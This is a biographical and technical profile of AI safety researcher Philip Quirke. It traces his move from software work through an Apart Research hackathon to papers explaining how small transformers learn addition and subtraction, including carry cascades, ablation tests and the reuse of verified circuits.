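# Philip Quirke: from software work to AI interpretability research

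## From software work to a 2023 hackathon report

Philip Quirke is an AI safety researcher who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the steps a trained neural network carries out internally. He previously worked in software and business analysis. His first known work in the field is *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (2023), an eight-page report he wrote alone at a weekend hackathon. The following year he was first author of a paper at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. ML Anthology's *Quirke, Philip* lists that paper and a position paper from 2025, and the ACL Anthology's page *Philip Quirke* adds one from 2026 on making interpretability research easier to audit. The hackathon report is interesting partly because it records his guess, as a newcomer, about how a network adds, made before he had looked inside one, which readers can compare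 with what he found later.

The fullest public account of Quirke's earlier career is a short one in *Philip Quirke*, his profile at FAR.AI, a research organisation where he later worked. According to the profile, he worked at several start-ups and large companies as an Agile coach (someone who trains teams to build software in short, repeated cycles), a software architect and developer, and a business and data analyst. He managed teams of up to 30 people. The profile lists no employers or years. His GitHub page, as of June 2024, placed him in Auckland, New Zealand, and held code for his transformer research but no work history. He appears to have no public CV, so the order and length of these jobs are unknown.

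Apart Research, the organisation behind the hackathon, says Quirke started out as an "IT professional with zero AI experience". That description comes from a late 2025 fundraising appeal, in which Apart had some reason to make his progress look large. In the 2023 report, Quirke himself says only that he knew little about analysing neural networks or the software for doing it.

### Inside a transformer

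The networks in his report and in the papers that followed are transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. In a language model, a token is usually a word or a piece of one. In the addition work, it is a single digit or sign. The network reads the first number, a plus sign, the second number and an equals sign, and then produces the answer one digit at a time.

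Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Addition requires them because the two digits in a column are several positions apart. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer then processes the information gathered at each position separately. The network Quirke wrote about has one layer of attention heads and one MLP layer, whereas large language models have many of each.

Training on many examples adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Nobody writes the resulting algorithm. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk for newcomers, Neel Nanda (2024), a prominent researcher in the field, compares recovering that algorithm to working backward from a compiled program, the machine code that a computer runs. Researchers look for circuits, sets of model parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. One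 way to check a proposed circuit is ablation, in which they replace one part's output with zero or an average value and see what stops working.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave an unusually complete example in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around to 0 at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around after 12. The network had learned to turn each number into a rotation about a circle, combine the rotations using trigonometric identities and read the answer off the total angle, using waves of only a few frequencies. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed those frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95%. Their main subject was grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to get unseen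 examples right.

### Apart's weekends

Apart Research is a remote-first organisation that tries to turn people with technical backgrounds into published AI safety researchers. They usually start at a weekend hackathon, which Apart Research has also called a research sprint or an Alignment Jam. The events are short so that people can try research without leaving their jobs. Apart Research counted 17 of these hackathons in 2023, with more than 1,000 participants and over 170 projects. Promising entrants could move on to Apart Lab, its online fellowship of three to six months with mentoring and project management.

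Apart invited people to an earlier interpretability jam in *Join the interpretability research hackathon*. They could take part online or in London, Aarhus or Tallinn, find teammates on Discord, and use one of Apart's small project ideas if they had none of their own. By January 2023, the announced format was 48 hours of work and a write-up on a standard template (Alignment Jam, 2023). Nanda was a speaker at that event, and the organisers pointed entrants to his list of more than 200 research ideas.

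One of Nanda's open problems, which the online table *Analysing training dynamics* reproduces, is to understand why a network learning five-digit addition improves in a separate sudden step for each digit. Quirke worked on this question at Alignment Jam #10, an interpretability weekend in 2023. His report cites Nanda's research but not the list of open problems, so Quirke may have come to the question by himself.

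### The puzzle in the loss curves

The problem began as a side experiment in an appendix. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition, using new random pairs of numbers at every step. With ten billion possible pairs, the same sum almost never repeated, and no grokking occurred. But the average loss had small bumps as it fell, which Nanda and colleagues explained by splitting the loss by answer digit. Each of the six digits (two five-digit numbers can have a six-digit total) had its own sudden drop in loss, which researchers call a phase change. The drop for token 0 began around step 150, and the drop for token 1 began around step 270.

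Quirke also quoted Nanda's observations that the order of the phase changes varied between training runs, though tokens 0 and 1 tended to come first, and that fifteen-digit addition showed sixteen phase changes. The paper had not explained the differences between the digits.

Quirke's abstract treats two experiments as one. It describes grokking in a model trained on 700 examples, then describes the per-digit phase changes as if they came from the same run. The grokking did come from that run, but the per-digit curves came from the one with unlimited data. The same mix-up appears in the hypothesis, where Quirke expected an initial period of memorisation. That is a natural expectation for a network that sees the same 700 sums repeatedly, but much less so for one that rarely sees a sum twice.

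### A jigsaw and five tasks

Quirke started from a friend's scheme for finishing a jigsaw as fast as possible. Sixty people stand round a table, each holding one piece of a 60-piece puzzle. Everyone knows which way up their piece goes, but nobody has seen the picture, and players may put a piece down only when they are certain of its place. They place the four corner pieces first, then the eight edge pieces next to the corners, then eight more edge pieces together with the four inner pieces diagonal to the corners, and so on towards the middle. This order emerges without anyone directing the players, because most pieces can't be placed until a neighbouring piece is down.

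In the analogy, the players are neurons, each with one very simple job, and the rounds of play are stretches of training. Quirke assumed that a network likewise learns addition as a few tasks. "Base" tasks depend on no other task and tend to be learned early, while "compound" tasks become useful only once the base tasks they rely on mostly work.

He proposed three base tasks, each of which looks at a single column of the sum and ignores its neighbours:

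- **BaseAdd** adds the two digits and drops any carry, so 5 + 6 gives 1.
- **ForceCarry** records whether the two digits reach 10 or more and so send a 1 to the next column. It is false for 4 + 5 and true for 5 + 5.
- **Sum9** records whether the two digits add up to exactly 9.

Two compound tasks can use the information from ForceCarry and Sum9, which do not correct any digits by themselves. UseForceCarry adds 1 to a column when ForceCarry is true of the column to its right. UseSum9 handles a column that sums to 9 and also receives a carry. The carry turns the 9 into 10, so another 1 moves to the left. Several such columns in a row produce a carry cascade, as in 445 + 555 = 1000.

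The sum 22662 + 22342 in Quirke's report needs all five tasks. The last two columns of the table give the answer digit after each compound task.

| Column | Digits | BaseAdd | ForceCarry | Sum9 | After UseForceCarry | After UseSum9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-thousands | 2 + 2 | 4 | no | no | 4 | 4 |
| Thousands | 2 + 2 | 4 | no | no | 4 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 6 + 3 | 9 | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
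| Tens | 6 + 4 | 0 | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 2 + 2 | 4 | no | no | 4 | 4 |

BaseAdd alone would give 44904, which has two wrong digits. The tens column produces a carry, so UseForceCarry changes the hundreds digit from 9 to 0, giving 44004. The hundreds column summed to 9 before that carry, so UseSum9 carries a 1 to the thousands column, giving the correct answer, 45004.

Quirke also predicted how much each task would help. BaseAdd is always right in the units column. In the other four columns, he expected BaseAdd to give the correct digit 50% of the time, UseForceCarry to add 45 percentage points, and UseSum9 to add the last 5.

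He did not show the count behind these figures, but it is easy to reconstruct. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and 10 add up to exactly 9. So a column receives a carry in 45% of sums because the digits to its right add up to 10 or more, and in up to another 5% because those digits add up to 9 and receive a carry themselves (a tenth of roughly a half). BaseAdd fails in exactly those cases. The tens column is an exception to his figures because the units column never receives a carry, so BaseAdd should reach 55% there and UseSum9 should add nothing.

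### How well the guess fitted

As arithmetic, the scheme holds together. As an account of Nanda's curves it is shakier.

Three of the tasks (BaseAdd, UseForceCarry and UseSum9) raise accuracy. Quirke argued that a network could find them in any order, so the order of the phase changes would vary from run to run. He noted that this needed more work because he did not know whether the order could also differ from digit to digit, as it would have to in order to explain the separate curves for each digit.

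Quirke explained the sixteen phase changes of fifteen-digit addition as one for BaseAdd, which arrives in all columns at about the same time, and fifteen for UseForceCarry, which arrives column by column. On his account, the phase change for UseSum9 would be too small to see. The total is right, but Nanda counted one phase change for each answer digit, whereas Quirke's account implies two for most digits, the first of them shared. It is also unclear why UseForceCarry should arrive column by column. By Quirke's definition, it needs only ForceCarry from the adjacent column, and ForceCarry ignores incoming carries. Only UseSum9 creates a chain in which one column's result must be computed before another's.

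The report's weakest point is its explanation of why the network tends to learn certain tokens first. Quirke took token 0 to be the units digit, and reasoned that a network would learn it early because it never needs a carry. But Nanda numbered the answer from the left, so token 0 is the leading digit, which is always 0 or 1, and the easy units digit is token 5. Quirke had therefore explained nearly the opposite of the actual observation.

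A more likely reason for the early drop is that the leading digit has only two possible values, and the leftmost column alone determines which is correct in nine sums out of ten, the exception being when that column adds up to 9. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes a similar pattern in transformers that learn to add four numbers. Like Nanda's network, they learn the digits in an order unlike the human one, whether the answer is written forwards or in reverse.

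Quirke's analysis assumed that a person can work out the network's tasks by thinking about addition. He claimed, "without proof", that any other set of tasks would be fundamentally equivalent to his. The rotating circles of the modular network are a reason for caution, because few people would arrive at them from school arithmetic, and BaseAdd is itself addition modulo 10. Even if Quirke was right about what a network has to compute in each column, he had not addressed how it does so.

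### The experiments he left undone

He proposed a way to test the idea. He suggested sums such as 33333 + 88888, in which every column produces a carry, and 22222 + 44944, in which only the hundreds column does. The neurons that responded most strongly would be candidates for ForceCarry and UseForceCarry. He would then ablate those neurons by setting them to zero, run the same sums again and check that the carry disappeared. He planned the same search for Sum9 with sums such as 12345 + 87654, where every column adds up to 9, and for UseSum9 with 22662 + 22342 and 00550 + 00450.

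The ablation is the valuable half of the plan, since a neuron might respond strongly to 33333 + 88888 just because of the 8s. The plan lacks a control, though, to check that the same ablation leaves sums without carries intact. If it doesn't, the neurons may matter for addition in general.

Quirke ran none of these experiments, citing a lack of time and his limited knowledge of neural network analysis and of TransformerLens, a software library for examining transformers. His results section, with "results" in quotation marks, listed the hypothesis and the pending experiments. He still thought his approach might work on other problems. The approach was to start with how people solve a task, break that method into the smallest possible steps, and work out which steps depend on which and how often each is useful. Later that year, he and Barez tested the hypothesis and published the outcome in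 *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023).

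## Apart Research and the addition paper with Fazl Barez, 2023 to 2024

Quirke brought the hackathon idea to Apart Lab, Apart's fellowship, and tested it with Fazl Barez, a researcher at Apart and the University of Oxford. They released *Understanding Addition in Transformers* in October 2023, and ICLR accepted it for its 2024 conference. They found that the five tasks from the hackathon describe a trained network fairly well. They also found a kind of sum that the network gets wrong, and could explain why.

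In the acknowledgements, Quirke and Barez thank Esben Kran, Apart's director at the time, for organising the hackathon, and credit Apart Lab with supporting the project. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Apart's co-director, and Clement Neo commented on a draft. Neo also helped with the figures and became Quirke's co-author on the next study.

Apart Research had 24 fellows in 2023. Fellows ran their own projects and became first authors, while Apart set deadlines and reviewed drafts internally. Quirke is the first author on the addition paper and Barez is the second, which fits that arrangement.

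Barez worked in Oxford's engineering science department as well as at Apart. He had already co-authored papers with other people at Apart, including two on tools for examining individual neurons, Neuron to Graph and DeepDecipher. In 2025, Apart said most of its earliest papers were about interpretability because its former research director focused on it. Apart didn't name the director, but the description fits Barez. By November 2026, he was a senior researcher at the University of Oxford and led its Technical Safety and Governance lab, according to the university's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*.

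It is unclear how Quirke and Barez divided the work, because the paper's acknowledgements cover only other people's help. But the central idea was Quirke's, since he had written down the five tasks while working alone at the hackathon.

### The five tasks under new names

The network has a single layer with three attention heads. A question such as 12345+67890= and its six-digit answer make 18 tokens. Quirke and Barez trained the network on 1.8 million of the ten billion possible questions (an appendix gives about 1.5 million). That is less than 0.02%, so the network could not have succeeded by memorizing answers. Each experiment took only a few minutes on a single graphics processor, in an online notebook.

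Two of their choices affect how widely the results generalize. Random sums rarely contain a carry cascade, so they added extra sums with cascades to the training data. They also tried two, three and four attention heads and chose three because that version was the easiest to interpret. With two heads, individual heads appeared to do several tasks, and with four, two of the heads appeared to share one task. All three versions could add, but the clear division of tasks described below is from the three-head version.

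The hackathon's tasks had the same definitions in the paper but new names. BaseAdd became Base Add, ForceCarry became Make Carry 1, and Sum9 became Make Sum 9. The two compound tasks, UseForceCarry and UseSum9, became Use Carry 1 and Use Sum 9. The jigsaw also remained, in an appendix.

The first evidence for the tasks came from the learning curves. Quirke and Barez split the loss by answer digit, as Nanda and colleagues had done, and confirmed that the network learns each digit semi-independently. They then sorted the questions for each digit by the hardest task required. For the tens, hundreds and thousands digits, the losses on Base Add and Use Carry 1 questions start equally high. Both fall quickly at first, the Base Add loss faster, and then decline slowly.

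One would expect this lag if a network must add the digits of a column reliably before adjusting for a carry becomes useful. The lag also settles a question Quirke had left open at the hackathon, where he thought a network might find the tasks that raise accuracy, but in any order.

The units digit was easy, as Quirke had predicted. But the loss on the ten-thousands digit was also lower than on the middle digits throughout training. This difference persisted with other random seeds and in networks for 10-digit and 15-digit addition. Quirke and Barez noticed that the network uses all three heads at the equals sign, more than their account of the middle digits requires. They assumed that this allows a better method for the top two answer digits, but had not worked out what the method is.

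The tens digit also had an oddly high final loss of 0.046, compared with 0.008 for the hundreds digit and 0.003 for the thousands. Based on the five tasks, it should be the easiest of the three, since the only carry it can receive comes directly from the units column.

### How the network produces a digit

The network has to output the leading digit first, so it works from left to right, whereas people usually start from the units column. From the equals sign onwards, each of its three heads reads one column of the sum per step, moving one column to the right each time. The heads are one column apart, so together they cover three neighbouring columns. On a plot of which tokens the heads read, this makes two descending staircases, one for each number in the question.

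Quirke and Barez explain the thousands digit as follows:

- The third head reads the thousands column and does Base Add, which has ten possible results.
- The second head reads the hundreds column and determines whether it makes a carry, sums to exactly 9, or does neither.
- The first head reads the tens column and determines whether it makes a carry.
- The MLP layer combines the three results into the answer digit.

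The network adds 1 to a column if the column to its right produces a carry, or if that column sums to 9 and the next one to the right produces a carry.

The heads' results can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP layer has memorised the correct digit for each combination, like a lookup table. They argue that the layer is big enough to store 60 entries, but say they did not prove experimentally that it does. They left a detailed ablation of the layer to future work.

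They did test the heads, using sums that need only Base Add. They replaced one head's output with its average value and measured the loss. Removing the first or second head raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08, while removing the third raised it to 3.7. A loss of 0.05 means that the network gives the correct digit a probability of about 95%. A loss of 0.08 corresponds to about 92%, and 3.7 to about 2.5%, which is worse than picking a digit at random. An appendix gives slightly different figures and numbers the heads differently, but there too removing one head raises the loss sharply (to 4.7), while removing either of the other two has little effect.

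This is good evidence that the third head does Base Add. It also provides the control missing from Quirke's hackathon plan, because removing the heads that supposedly handle carries barely affects sums without carries. The evidence that those two heads handle carries is weaker. Removing the second head did more damage overall than removing the first, as the rule predicts, since the neighbouring column affects a digit much more often than the one beyond it.

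Quirke and Barez also found that the network calculates each answer digit one step before that digit appears in the output, though this result is less informative than it looks. They showed this by overwriting everything the network had computed at one token position at a time. Overwriting any of the first 11 positions, or the last one, had little effect, while overwriting one of the six in between mainly spoiled a single answer digit.

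Quirke and Barez believed that the network could have started sooner, since it sees the early columns of the second number before the equals sign, and they suggested that a compact algorithm might be easier to train. But a one-layer transformer has to do the calculation exactly one step ahead, whatever algorithm it has learned. Its heads read only the original tokens, so nothing it works out at one position can reach a later one, and its output at each position is a prediction of the next token.

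In the conference version, Quirke and Barez also checked whether the algorithm was a fluke by training a second five-digit network. They used a different random start and a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers during training), and made the network output a plus sign before the answer. The second network used the same tasks and had the same weakness as the first. An automated search found the purpose of many of its parts, though not all. They concluded that transformers trained on addition converge on a consistent algorithm, a broad claim given that the evidence was mainly two small networks of the same design.

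### Why 45 + 55 works and 445 + 555 fails

The rule uses columns no more than two places to the right, which is enough for 45 + 55. The hundreds column is empty, so Base Add gives 0. The tens column sums to 9 and the units column produces a carry, so the network adds 1 and gets the leading digit of 100 right.

In 445 + 555, the carry has to travel one column further. Applying the rule to each digit gives this:

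| Answer digit | Its own column | Next column | Column after that | Digit by the rule | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 5 = 10 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 5 = 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

For the thousands digit, the rule finds a 9 followed by another 9. Neither column produces a carry by itself, and the units column, where the carry starts, is out of range. The rule therefore gives 0000 instead of 1000. A person working from the right would get 1000, because the carry would already have reached the hundreds column when they got there.

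The problem does not show up in the network's average loss, which was about 0.01 across all digits, because it is rare. A failure in the thousands digit requires two consecutive columns that each sum to 9, followed by a carry from the units column, which happens in about one in 220 random sums. Quirke and Barez describe the network as unsafe to use on these sums. They predicted the failure from their analysis before confirming it in experiments, which is one of the better reasons to believe their account of the algorithm.

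There are few published numbers on the failure. The main evidence is that the loss on Use Sum 9 questions fluctuates during training and stays high for cascades. But an appendix table lists a final loss under 0.001 for Use Sum 9 questions, the lowest of any type. The example in the table is a simple case like 45 + 55, so the figure may have little to do with cascades. Quirke and Barez call the losses at this level of detail "not very informative" because some question types are much more common than others.

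Quirke and Barez assumed that such a small network lacks the capacity to do both carry tasks well, so it does the common one properly and the rare one only partly. They did not test this assumption in the paper, but Quirke's later study with Neo includes larger networks that handle cascading carries.

### The grants

In February 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, awarded Quirke $61,000. The list of grants that Zhang, a manager at the fund, posted online describes it as six months of funding for study, meant to help him move into AI safety research sooner. He was to produce a paper and software tools that would make complex abilities in machine learning models easier to understand. The first version of the addition paper was already public, so the grant did not pay for it. The promised paper and tools sound more like the study with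 Neo.

The grant shows that someone outside Apart thought Quirke was worth funding. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, report that the fund approved 19.3% of applications over those eleven months. It had also become somewhat stricter about interpretability projects, citing increased attention to the field from other funders and employers. But the fund did not publish its reasons for choosing Quirke, and applicants usually wrote the public descriptions of their grants. The fund was also familiar with Apart, to which it gave $272,800 the following month.

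Apart Research says Quirke's grants total $90,000 but does not list them, so the source of the other $29,000 or so is unclear.

### Apart's claim to have changed his career

In its November 2025 funding appeal, Apart Research presented Quirke as one of its success stories, describing his experience there as a "transformation" that led to five papers and to jobs at FAR.AI and Martian. Much of this wording, including the appeal's phrase "zero AI experience", is Quirke's own. In a testimonial on Apart's homepage, *From Idea to Impact*, he wrote that Apart "transformed my career and life trajectory in ways I never imagined possible" and that the change took less than two years.

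There is no reason to doubt that he meant it. But when Apart Research was short of money during an earlier campaign in 2025, it wrote that anecdotes mattered more to funders than it had expected and that it had used too few of them.

The paper is better evidence than the testimonial. It lists Apart as Quirke's affiliation, includes thanks to Apart for the hackathon and the fellowship, and has a co-author from Apart. The paper would probably not exist without Apart, but it is much harder to say whether Quirke would have found another way into the field. He had years of experience in software and data analysis, he chose to enter the hackathon, and he later won a grant that would have let him study full-time for six months.

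Quirke is also unusual among the people Apart has worked with. By November 2025, Apart Research counted over 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 job placements, or roughly one fellow for every 50 participants and one placement for every 170. Apart intended only a small share of participants to reach the later stages, and argues that people who leave early still gain research experience.

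Apart Research had counted 26 placements in its appeal from the middle of that year, with the same 105 fellows and 22 publications, so the later update may not have covered everything. The placements are also not all separate successes, since Apart Research says four people, presumably including Quirke, became research leads on one new interpretability team at Martian.

Quirke's career shows that a newcomer can go from a weekend hackathon to a first-author paper at a major conference by this route, but not how often that happens. It also doesn't show how much such success depends on Apart's training rather than on its skill at choosing people who would have done well anyway. To separate these effects, Apart would need to follow up hackathon entrants with similar backgrounds and projects who did not get a fellowship.

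## The addition and subtraction study with Clement Neo, 2024 to 2026

The one-layer network could not follow a carry through several columns. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) presented two-layer networks that could. They also copied a trained addition network into a larger one and trained the larger network to subtract as well. They revised the paper for more than two years, adding many experiments and narrowing its claims.

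Clement Neo, who had helped with the first addition paper, is the second author of this one. It lists his affiliations as Apart Research and Oxford, and gives only Quirke and Barez the label "core research contributor". He later worked in Singapore. NTU's *TAISP Talk on Mechanistic Interpretability with Clement Neo* (2025) describes him as a researcher at the university's Digital Trust Centre and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. An event listing from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, adds that he was a lab advisor at Apart. Lorong AI's *AI Wednesdays* gives his employer as the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which is a different organisation from the Institute. His ACL Anthology page, *Clement Neo*, includes TinySQL, a later project with Quirke, and research on how chat models refuse harmful requests.

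All three authors gave Apart as an affiliation in 2024. By 2026 Quirke was at Martian and Barez was at Oxford.

### One paper under three titles

| Date | Title | Networks studied | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* | Seven for addition, seven for addition and subtraction | Researchers can fully verify an addition network and reuse it inside a larger one |
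| February 2025 | *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* | 44 | Networks can add numbers of up to 13 digits with over 99.999% accuracy, and can adapt the same parts for subtraction |
| October 2025, revised by July 2026 | *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* | 46 | 29 networks make fewer than ten errors per million questions, and the 27 of these that can add share a circuit skeleton |

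The first title is about trust in language models, while the last mentions only addition and subtraction. The accuracy threshold also loosened, from one error per million to ten per million. In 2024, the authors called the reuse of verified circuits "a significant step towards safety and interpretability". By July 2026, they made no claim that their findings transfer to large models.

The first version came out in the same month as Quirke's grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, so the grant could have paid only for later work on the study. As part of that later work, Quirke put the trained networks online, with files listing what each part does, and wrote notebooks for training and analysing more of them.

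### The known-good standard

The 2024 version proposed a standard called "known-good", with three conditions:

1. Researchers understand the network's algorithm and the circuits that carry it out.
2. They have identified and tested every kind of edge case.
3. The network makes at most one error in a million predictions.

Accuracy on random questions is not a sufficient test because the hardest sums are so rare. In 55555 + 44445, a carry has to pass through every column. Quirke and colleagues put the frequency of such sums at 0.002%, though multiplying the probabilities for each column gives about 0.0045%. A million random questions would therefore contain only about 20 to 45 of them. They built a separate set of test questions by hand to cover the edge cases, which was possible because the rules of arithmetic determine what those cases are. Nobody could write such a list for most of what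 language models do.

A million questions is also a small test for such a strict standard. The two-layer, five-digit networks answered all their questions correctly, but the confidence intervals in the 2026 version show that a network with no errors in a million could still have a true error rate as high as 3.7 per million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3.7 million questions without an error.

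In 2024 the authors declared all seven of their addition networks known-good. A later table appears to list the same seven. One of them, a six-digit network, made two errors in a million questions, which is one more than the standard allows.

### Following a long carry

To get the leading digit right, the network needs to know whether a carry will arrive from the far right before it has written anything. In the account that Quirke, Neo and Barez give, it starts by assigning each column one of three carry values:

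- **1** if the digits add up to 10 or more, so the column definitely produces a carry.
- **0** if they add up to 8 or less, so it definitely does not.
- **Uncertain** if they add up to 9, so it produces a carry only if it receives one.

This merges two tasks from the hackathon, ForceCarry and Sum9. The network then resolves the uncertain values. A column with a definite value keeps it, and an uncertain column takes the resolved value of the column to its right. A units column that sums to 9 counts as 0, because nothing can carry into it. (The printed formulas contain slips. The one from 2024, for example, gives no value for a column that sums to exactly 8.)

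For 555 + 448, the steps are:

| Column | Sum of digits | Carry value | Resolved value | Carry received | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 = 9 | uncertain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 = 9 | uncertain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 8 = 13 | 1 | 1 | none | 3 |

The units column definitely produces a carry, which settles the tens column, and that settles the hundreds column. The hundreds column's resolved value, 1, is the leading digit of the answer. Each remaining digit is the last digit of its column's sum after adding any incoming carry, which gives 1003. If the second number were 444, the units column would sum to 9 and count as 0. Both uncertain columns would then become 0, and the answer would be 999.

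The one-layer network could look only two columns to the right, whereas this procedure can pass a carry along any number of columns.

### What the second layer adds

Quirke and Barez had assumed that the one-layer network lacked the capacity to handle both carry tasks well. The later experiments suggest that the problem was more specifically a lack of depth. Increasing the number of heads from three to four or five did not reduce the loss, and neither did replacing the equals sign with the word "equals", which gave the network more steps before it had to answer. Adding more cascades to the training data made learning faster but no more accurate. A second layer helped, but only with three heads per layer; a version with two heads per layer also fell short.

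Heads in the second layer can read what the first layer computed at other token positions, which heads in a one-layer network cannot do. In the million-question test, a one-layer network made 12,621 errors. If the questions were random, about 13,500 should have contained a cascade too long for the one-layer rule, so such cascades could explain nearly all of its errors.

The two-layer design worked well for longer numbers too. No network handling up to 13 digits made more than three errors per million. A 14-digit network made 199 errors, while a 15-digit one, which trained for longer, made ten.

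### Evidence that the network works this way

The three-way carry was the authors' third hypothesis. Their first was that the new network used the same tasks as the old one but handled sums of 9 more accurately. They dropped it because the network seemed to have too few working parts before the first answer digit to do the calculation that way. Their second hypothesis, that the network stored the full total of each column, from 0 to 18, failed testing.

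Principal component analysis, a method for finding the main ways in which a set of values varies, supported the third hypothesis. When the authors applied it to the outputs of certain attention heads, the questions fell into three clusters that matched the three carry values. They also wrote the procedure as an ordinary program, which did a million additions without error. This result confirms that the procedure adds correctly but is no evidence that the network follows it.

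The 2024 evidence was weakest for the step that solves the cascade, in which the network combines carry values from several columns. The authors say in the abstract that they "fully verify" an addition network, but in the body they only "posit" that the MLP layer does the combining. They had no tool for examining that layer the way they had examined the heads. In the 2026 version, they say that earlier work had not confirmed this step.

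They tested it with activation patching, which replaces an internal value from one run of the network with the value from another. For example, a researcher could run the network on 555 + 448 and copy the value thought to hold the carry into a run on 555 + 444. If that value controls the carry, the leading digit of the second answer should change from 0 to 1. This is better evidence than ablation, because deleting a part can spoil an answer for many reasons, while a swap should produce one particular wrong answer.

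The patching tests indicated that the network reads the carry in its second layer when it produces an answer digit. Quirke and colleagues call this "lazy propagation" ("lazy" is a programmer's term for work put off until the result is needed). A second-layer location makes sense because first-layer heads cannot read a value worked out at another position. Their step-by-step map of the five-digit network puts some of the combining in first-layer heads.

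Patching also revealed an odd duplication in the five-digit network. To produce the hundreds digit, the network looks at the tens column again and relies on the carry it has already resolved only when the two disagree, although it could have reused that carry from the start. The authors think this is because the network first learned a shortcut that was right about 90% of the time, and later learned to correct it with the resolved carry.

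### How complete the account is

In another test, the authors counted each head or MLP layer at each token position as a separate node. The five-digit addition network has 152 nodes, and their map assigns a role to 48 of them. The network retained 94% of its accuracy when they kept those 48 and disrupted the rest, but none when they kept a random set of 48 instead.

The comparison with random nodes makes it hard to argue that any sufficiently large part of the network would work as well. But a loss of 6% is large for a network that otherwise makes no errors in a million questions, and would leave it less accurate than the one-layer network. Some of the loss may come from the disruption itself, which gives the remaining nodes inputs that did not occur in training. Even so, the 48 nodes are not a complete account by the known-good standard.

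The authors also used an automated search to look for the same tasks in their other networks. The search checks which digits a node reads, which answer digits it affects and what happens after ablation. They found the same basic structure in all 27 accurate networks that can add, of which 13 were trained only on addition and 14 on both operations. These networks varied in size and random start, so the result is much broader than the two-network comparison in the first addition paper. The search can find only tasks that researchers have described in advance, so the result is less informative about what else the networks do.

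### Reusing addition for subtraction

Subtraction has a similar cascade. In 1000 − 1, the units column must borrow from the tens, which must borrow from the hundreds, and so on. The same three-way scheme applies. A column definitely borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, definitely does not if the upper digit is larger, and is uncertain if they are equal.

Negative answers make subtraction harder. The questions 10009 − 10000 and 10009 − 20000 differ in one digit, but the answers are 9 and −9991. The network outputs the sign first, so it must determine which number is larger before it outputs any digits. It can do this by comparing the digits from the left until two differ. Networks in the study either reuse the three-way borrow values for this or make a separate comparison, and sometimes use one method for some digits and the other for the rest. One network starts predicting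 the sign after the first token. If the first digit is 8 or 9, the answer is more likely to be positive, and the network uses this clue although it is sometimes misleading.

To test reuse, the authors copied the weights of an addition network known to work into part of a larger, untrained one. They then trained the whole network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. One of the resulting networks used 96 nodes, 48 of them copied from the addition network. Of these 48, 42 helped with addition, 40 with subtractions that have a positive answer and 29 with subtractions that have a negative answer, so many helped with more than one kind of question. The authors suggest that sharing is easy because each operation turns a pair of digits into a single digit.

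This is good evidence that the network adapts addition circuits for subtraction. But that adaptation is a problem for the original idea of reusing *verified* circuits, because training changes the inserted parts. Once a node is also used for subtraction, the earlier verification no longer covers everything it does, so researchers have to check it again. Knowing its original role should still make that easier.

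The authors tried to preserve the inserted parts by copying the original weights back every 100 training steps, which made the networks less accurate. When they reset only the attention heads, one network made 3 addition errors and 8 subtraction errors per million. Another, in which they also reset the MLP layers, made 3,120 subtraction errors.

Insertion did not reliably improve accuracy either. The table compares networks of the same length from the 2026 version, with errors per million questions:

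| Digits | Trained from scratch: addition | Trained from scratch: subtraction | With inserted addition network: addition | With inserted addition network: subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 50 | 1,196 |
| 9 | 1 | 33 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 295 | 6 | 7 |
| 11 | 0 | 13 | 11,066 | 1,120 |

Each row compares just two networks, which also differ in training length and, in most cases, random start. The differences in their results may therefore have little to do with insertion.

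The researchers also explain subtraction less completely than addition. When they kept only the mapped nodes in networks that do both, the networks could still add but got worse at subtraction. They traced this loss to spare heads in the last layer that deliver borrows, and restoring a small group of these heads recovered subtraction. They also revised their explanation of how a network chooses between operations. In 2025 they had proposed that shared nodes produce the results for all three kinds of question, and that a few heads read the operator and the sign so that the MLP layers can pick the right result. In their 2026 tests they found no simple switch of this kind. The choice is spread across many internal values, which feed into a final step that all the operations share.

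### Whether large models add this way

These networks may reveal little about large language models. They have at most four layers, are trained only on arithmetic and receive every digit as a separate token. A language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else and may not learn the same algorithm.

The evidence from larger models mostly supports the objection. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds using one pathway that estimates the total and another that computes its last digit exactly. Quirke and colleagues discuss that study in the 2026 version and do not claim that their circuits transfer.

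Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found another method in three mid-sized language models. The models represent numbers as points on a helix, a kind of spiral, and appear to add by rotating these points. This method is closer to the clock-like network of Nanda and colleagues than to anything in Quirke's work.

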